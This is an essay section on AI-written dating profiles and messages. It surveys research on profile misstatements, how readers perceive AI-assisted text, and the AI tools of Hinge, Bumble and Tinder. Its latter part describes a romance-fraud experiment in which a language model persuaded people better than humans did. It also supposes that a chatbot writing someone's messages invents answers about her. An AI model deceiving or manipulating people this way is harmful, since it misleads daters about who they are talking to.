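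An assistant asked only to improve her English might also add the same word, turning "pilot data" into "robust pilot data", and she would be responsible for the claim. Qian and colleagues found that evaluative and elaborative terms stood out among the vocabulary that gave AI writing away. After any such edit, she should compare the new draft with her own and look for adjectives she didn't write.

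## Dating profiles and AI-written introductions

Unlike grant reviewers, who mainly judge a project, people who read dating profiles are judging a person. No institution makes daters sign a statement that their profile is their own work, and the reader is a private individual with no review panel or personnel file to consult. The reader's advantage over most employers is that, if the profile appeals to them, the two people will probably meet within weeks, and height, age and charm are easier to judge in person.

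### What daters misstated before AI

*Separating Fact From Fiction* (Toma, Hancock and Ellison, 2008) compared the dating profiles of 40 men and 40 women in New York with their measured height and weight and the ages on their driving licences. The participants had answered advertisements for a study of self-presentation that didn't mention deception. The researchers ignored differences of up to half an inch in height or five pounds in weight.

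| | Daters who misstated it | Average error among all daters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60% | 9 pounds |
| Height | 48% | 0.8 inches |
| Age | 19% | About half a year |

81 percent of daters had misstated their age, height or weight, but mostly by amounts that would be hard to notice on a date. Men tended to add height and women to take off weight. The largest errors were 3 inches and 35 pounds. Most of the errors seem to have been deliberate. Daters who had misstated their age usually admitted that it was inaccurate. Admissions matched actual errors much less closely for height and weight, so some of those errors may have been honest mistakes, although they mostly flattered the dater.

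The daters tended to disapprove of lying. Toma and colleagues asked them how acceptable it was to lie about each topic, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable), and every topic averaged below 3. Daters were strictest about lies concerning children (1.56) and relationship status (1.76), and most lenient about lies concerning income (2.56) and interests (2.59), such as falsely claiming to love hiking.

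Ellison, Hancock and Toma (2011), in *Profile as promise*, interviewed 37 of the same people to find out why daters accept some misstatements and resent others. They conclude that daters treat a profile as a promise that the person who turns up won't differ fundamentally from the person described. A small error doesn't break that promise. One participant didn't care if a man who claimed to be six feet tall was really 5'11", but did care if he was 5'5".

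Daters were also more forgiving of misstatements about things a person could still change. A woman who worked in sales had listed her field as marketing because she hoped to move into it, but she thought it would be unacceptable for a janitor to claim to be a chief executive. Other misstatements may deceive hardly anyone, because readers expect them. If readers assume that men add an inch, they will correctly infer that a man who writes 5'10" is 5'9". As with inflated résumés, though, a man who truthfully writes 5'9" will then seem shorter than he is.

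Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) describes a date that fits the idea of a promise. Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago, met a man through Hinge who was shorter than his profile claimed, which the article calls a common white lie. He also had no job, although his profile said he did. The missing job matters more to a possible relationship than an extra inch of height, because it can affect where a couple lives and who pays the rent.

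People can be too generous with themselves when deciding what they have promised. One woman in the interviews listed herself as a non-smoker because she would quit if she met the right man. A man who can't stand smoke would probably not accept this. Ellison and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have made up justifications afterwards, since the interviewers asked them to explain inaccuracies in their profiles. A fairer test is whether the claim will be true, or close enough for the reader, by the first date.

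### Tools that write and tools that comment

Hinge's AI tools comment on what daters write but don't write it for them. In January 2025, Hinge launched Prompt Feedback, which evaluates daters' answers to the short prompts on their profiles (Hinge, 2025). It responds with "Great Answer", "Try a Small Change" or "Go a Little Deeper", and may ask for more detail. According to *How Prompt Feedback Helps You Get Unstuck While Keeping Your Voice* (Kwok and Vanderbilt, 2025), early prototypes might have softened a joke or asked for more when understatement was the point, so the team adjusted the tool to hold back when an answer relies on humour or cultural references.

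A second Hinge feature, Convo Starters, gives tips for a first message based on the other person's profile. Hinge (2026) says in its guide to using AI in dating that neither feature provides text to copy and paste. Logan Ury, the company's lead relationship scientist, advises daters to treat AI as "your wingman, not your ghostwriter".

In February, Bumble (2026) announced a similar tool that gives feedback on bios and prompts as users write them. Its new assistant, Bee, may do more of the writing. According to Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026), Bee will help users create and improve their profiles, but Bumble won't encourage AI-generated photos or messages. The Next Web (2026) reports that Bee can also interview users and introduce them to each other, after which they carry on the conversation themselves.

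Tinder has experimented with AI profile helpers and with AI partners for practising conversation, according to TechRadar's *Hinge adds AI-inspired Convo Starters to help daters stop overthinking*. In *Powering Dating Connections with Responsible Generative AI*, Match Group, which owns both Tinder and Hinge, says it wants AI to support authentic connections and to help users "put their best foot forward". Those aims conflict when an assistant can write a more appealing profile than the user could.

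Hinge asks every dater to be "open and sincere". Its more specific rule, in its published AI principles, bars daters from using AI images, audio or video to misrepresent themselves, but doesn't mention text, which is easier to generate than any of these.

Tools that comment on a dating profile affect its honesty differently from tools that write it. Suppose a man completes the prompt "I'm overly competitive about" with "everything", which Hinge lists as a cliché. A tool that comments can ask him for an example. If he once demanded a recount at a village vegetable show, he can write that, and readers learn something about him. A tool that writes has to supply the example or joke for him, so readers learn less about him.

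Commenting has its own weaknesses. A request for vivid detail may tempt people to invent some, and the tool can't check whether the details are true. It also does less for people who know what they want to say but struggle to write it, such as those with dyslexia or those writing in a second language. An assistant that corrects their sentences without adding charm might help them more. Anyone who wants a finished profile can still get one from a general chatbot, regardless of Hinge's policy.

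### How readers react

Readers who don't know about AI help may think better of the writer. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time.

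Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made the same writers seem friendlier by 4.5 points, more confident by 7.8 and more optimistic by 9.6. It also tended to make them seem better educated. The writers seemed more alike too, because AI help made the least confident writers seem about 18 points more confident and the most confident writers less than 3 points more confident.

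The experiment used political paragraphs rather than dating profiles, but people choosing a partner care about warmth and confidence at least as much as people reading about politics do. It also gives some support to tools that make daters write first. Across 20 ratings, AI help shifted readers' impressions by about 10 points on average when the model had only a writer's bullet points or a number showing how far the writer agreed. The shift was still 5 or 6 points when the model revised a full paragraph, and warning writers about such changes did not make them edit more.

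Suspicion has the opposite effect on trust. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. The hosts had written all the profiles, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had generated them. In the first experiment, with 389 people, the average trust rating was 66.6 out of 100 whether participants believed that humans or AI had written every profile.

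Trust ratings changed when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and host-written profiles. In the second experiment, the more strongly people suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. The third experiment, with 208 people, included profiles that others had already judged to be AI-like. The average trust rating for these profiles was 71.1 among participants who thought hosts had written everything, but 66.2 among those told about the mixture and asked to guess each profile's origin before rating it.

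In that last group, profiles that participants called "definitely human-written" averaged 78.3, and those called "definitely AI-generated" averaged 61.7. This gap probably overstates how much suspicion lowers scores, since people may also attribute profiles they dislike to AI. In the comparison between randomly assigned groups, which avoids that problem, the loss was roughly 3 to 5 points.

Every host whom participants trusted less in these experiments had written their own profile. Daters who write their own could be distrusted in the same way, because most people are hardly better than chance at recognising AI-written self-descriptions. Participants rarely called the supposedly AI-written profiles inaccurate. They more often said the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and one wondered what else a host who used AI would "be lazy about". The worry about laziness could be stronger in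 dating, where effort is a sign of interest.

The results may not carry over to dating. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no such effect for text messages and points out that people may see AI differently in a business setting like Airbnb. But *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites a study that found a similar loss of trust in online dating.

Surveys suggest that daters accept advice from AI more readily than ghostwriting. Fortune (2025) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of about 1,000 dating app users, in which nearly half said AI made no difference to them when creating a profile or talking to matches. Generation Z was more uncomfortable than older users with having AI draft answers and messages or alter photos. In Hinge's research, 52 percent of Generation Z daters who use AI said they had used it to check the tone of a message before sending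 it, and 88 percent of Hinge's users were uncomfortable with AI-generated profile photos. Hinge benefits from results that favour the kind of tool it offers, but the Bloomberg survey supports the same conclusion.

### When the facts are true and the jokes are borrowed

A land surveyor gives an assistant these notes for his profile: "swim in the sea all year. rescue greyhound, hates rain. want something serious." He asks it to make him sound funny, and it writes:

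> I swim in the sea in January. My greyhound refuses to go out in drizzle. One of us is a rescue.

A woman likes the last line of a man's dating profile and agrees to meet him. He is kind and attentive but takes her jokes literally. By the end of the evening, she is fairly sure that he didn't write the profile. Every fact in it was true, so if it misled her, it was only about his skill with words and who wrote it.

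The surveyor could reply that people have always had this kind of help. A writer for DatingNews describes sending countless screenshots of messages to a group chat to ask how to respond. Hinge has begun to let friends and family have a say in users' profiles, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026). The surveyor could add that being funny in three short sentences has little to do with being a good partner. Kimberly Hill, a dating coach quoted by DatingNews, has clients who say they could show who they really are if they could only get a date. On this view, the joke gets the surveyor a fair hearing, and the woman can make up her own mind over dinner, losing only an evening if she is disappointed.

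The woman could answer that, unlike an employer hiring a surveyor, she was choosing someone to talk to, and she chose him for the way he seemed to talk. According to Hinge, a like on a written answer was 47 percent more likely to lead to a date in 2024 than a like on a photo, so daters seem to take the words seriously. She may also have passed over a man who was funny in person but less polished in writing. The surveyor doesn't gain much either from being chosen for a quality he lacks. Ury warns that people who let AI take over may end up with someone who "fell for a version of you that doesn't exist".

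Treating the profile as a promise helps to settle how much this matters. Readers expect a profile to contain a person's best lines, so a man with a dry sense of humour can borrow one without misleading them much. The surveyor doesn't have that sense of humour and can't develop it by Friday. His friends would know this and might tell him that the joke doesn't sound like him, but an assistant can't detect the mismatch from three short notes. It may also give thousands of other daters the same dry voice, and readers will then learn as little from a dry joke as employers on Freelancer.com learn from a tailored cover letter.

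Refusing to help would still be excessive, because the harm is small, readers can discover the truth quickly, and no rule or signed statement forbids the help. But before the assistant writes any jokes, it could ask what the dog does when it rains. If the surveyor answers, "stands in the doorway and looks at me like i ordered it," the assistant should suggest that he use the line as it is. It is funnier than the assistant's version, he said it without trying, and it sounds like the man she will meet.

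If he has nothing like that to offer and still wants the jokes, the assistant can write them and mention once that a date will expect the same humour in person. It could also offer a plainer profile that describes the swimming and the dog and, if he agrees this is true, says he is quiet. Fewer people might reply, but those who did would be more likely to want a quiet man.

### When the assistant also writes the messages

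Emilia, a 41-year-old Polish woman, goes further than the surveyor and has an AI chatbot answer her Tinder matches for her. She has been divorced for five years and has a school-age child and a demanding job. In naTemat's *ChatGPT odpowiada za mnie na Tinderze, faceci są zachwyceni* ("ChatGPT answers for me on Tinder, the guys are delighted"), she explains that she has no time for the hours of conversation that come before a meeting. Her matches find her very interesting. Using a chatbot this way is known as "chatfishing", after "catfishing", the use of a false identity online.

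Emilia exists and wants to meet the men she is writing to, so she is not committing romance fraud. A fraudster invents a person and a love affair to take the victim's money, and no assistant should help with any part of that. But research on such fraud shows how persuasive a model can be in a long conversation. In an experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people exchanged messages with a human and with a language model for seven days. They trusted the model more than the human, and were more likely to try an app when the request came from the model.

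A profile addresses everyone, and most readers assume its owner has polished it, but they interpret messages differently. When a man tells Emilia about his father's illness and gets a thoughtful reply, he assumes she read what he wrote and thought about it. If the chatbot wrote the reply and she only skimmed it, he is wrong about both her attention and her wit. He may also have told her things he wouldn't have typed into a chatbot.

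The risk of false statements also grows with every message. The surveyor could check three sentences, but a man who chats for a week will ask Emilia where she grew up, what she is reading and whether she wants more children. If the chatbot doesn't have the answer, it has to ask her, avoid the question or make something up. By the time they meet, he may remember answers that she has never seen. Meeting her can still correct his mistake, but he stands to lose more than an evening after weeks of messages.

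The comparison with a friend's help is weaker here too, because a friend who secretly conducts the whole conversation is taking Emilia's place, which goes well beyond suggesting a reply to one awkward message. Emilia also learns little about the man she is supposed to be getting to know, because she hardly reads his messages. If he uses a chatbot as well, they will both arrive at the restaurant expecting to get on, though they know almost nothing about each other.

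Dating experts disagree about how much help with messages is acceptable. An article posted by Vanderbilt University (2026) quotes Ury, who recommends using AI for feedback on a profile and for date ideas but advises against copying and pasting messages from a chatbot. The dating coach Erika Ettin would allow AI only for proofreading. Ettin's limit seems too strict, because a dater who takes a topic from AI still decides what to say about it. Ury's advice is about right for most people, though someone writing in a second language could reasonably paste in a translation of their own words.

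An assistant that drafts a reply for Emilia should therefore work from what she wants to say, and ask her for any fact it needs to answer a match's question. If a man asks whether she writes her own messages, it shouldn't help her claim that she does. An assistant that sends replies without showing them to her has a harder problem, because it is itself talking to the man. Anthropic's honesty rules cover anyone Claude interacts with, so Claude would have good reason not to pose as her.

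Emilia's real problem is a lack of time, and she could solve it by chatting less. In Canada, Bumble has been testing Suggest a Date, a feature that lets users signal that they are ready to meet. On Tinder, an assistant could help her say the same thing in her own message: "I'm hopeless at chatting on here because of work and my kid, but I'd like to meet you. Coffee on Saturday?"
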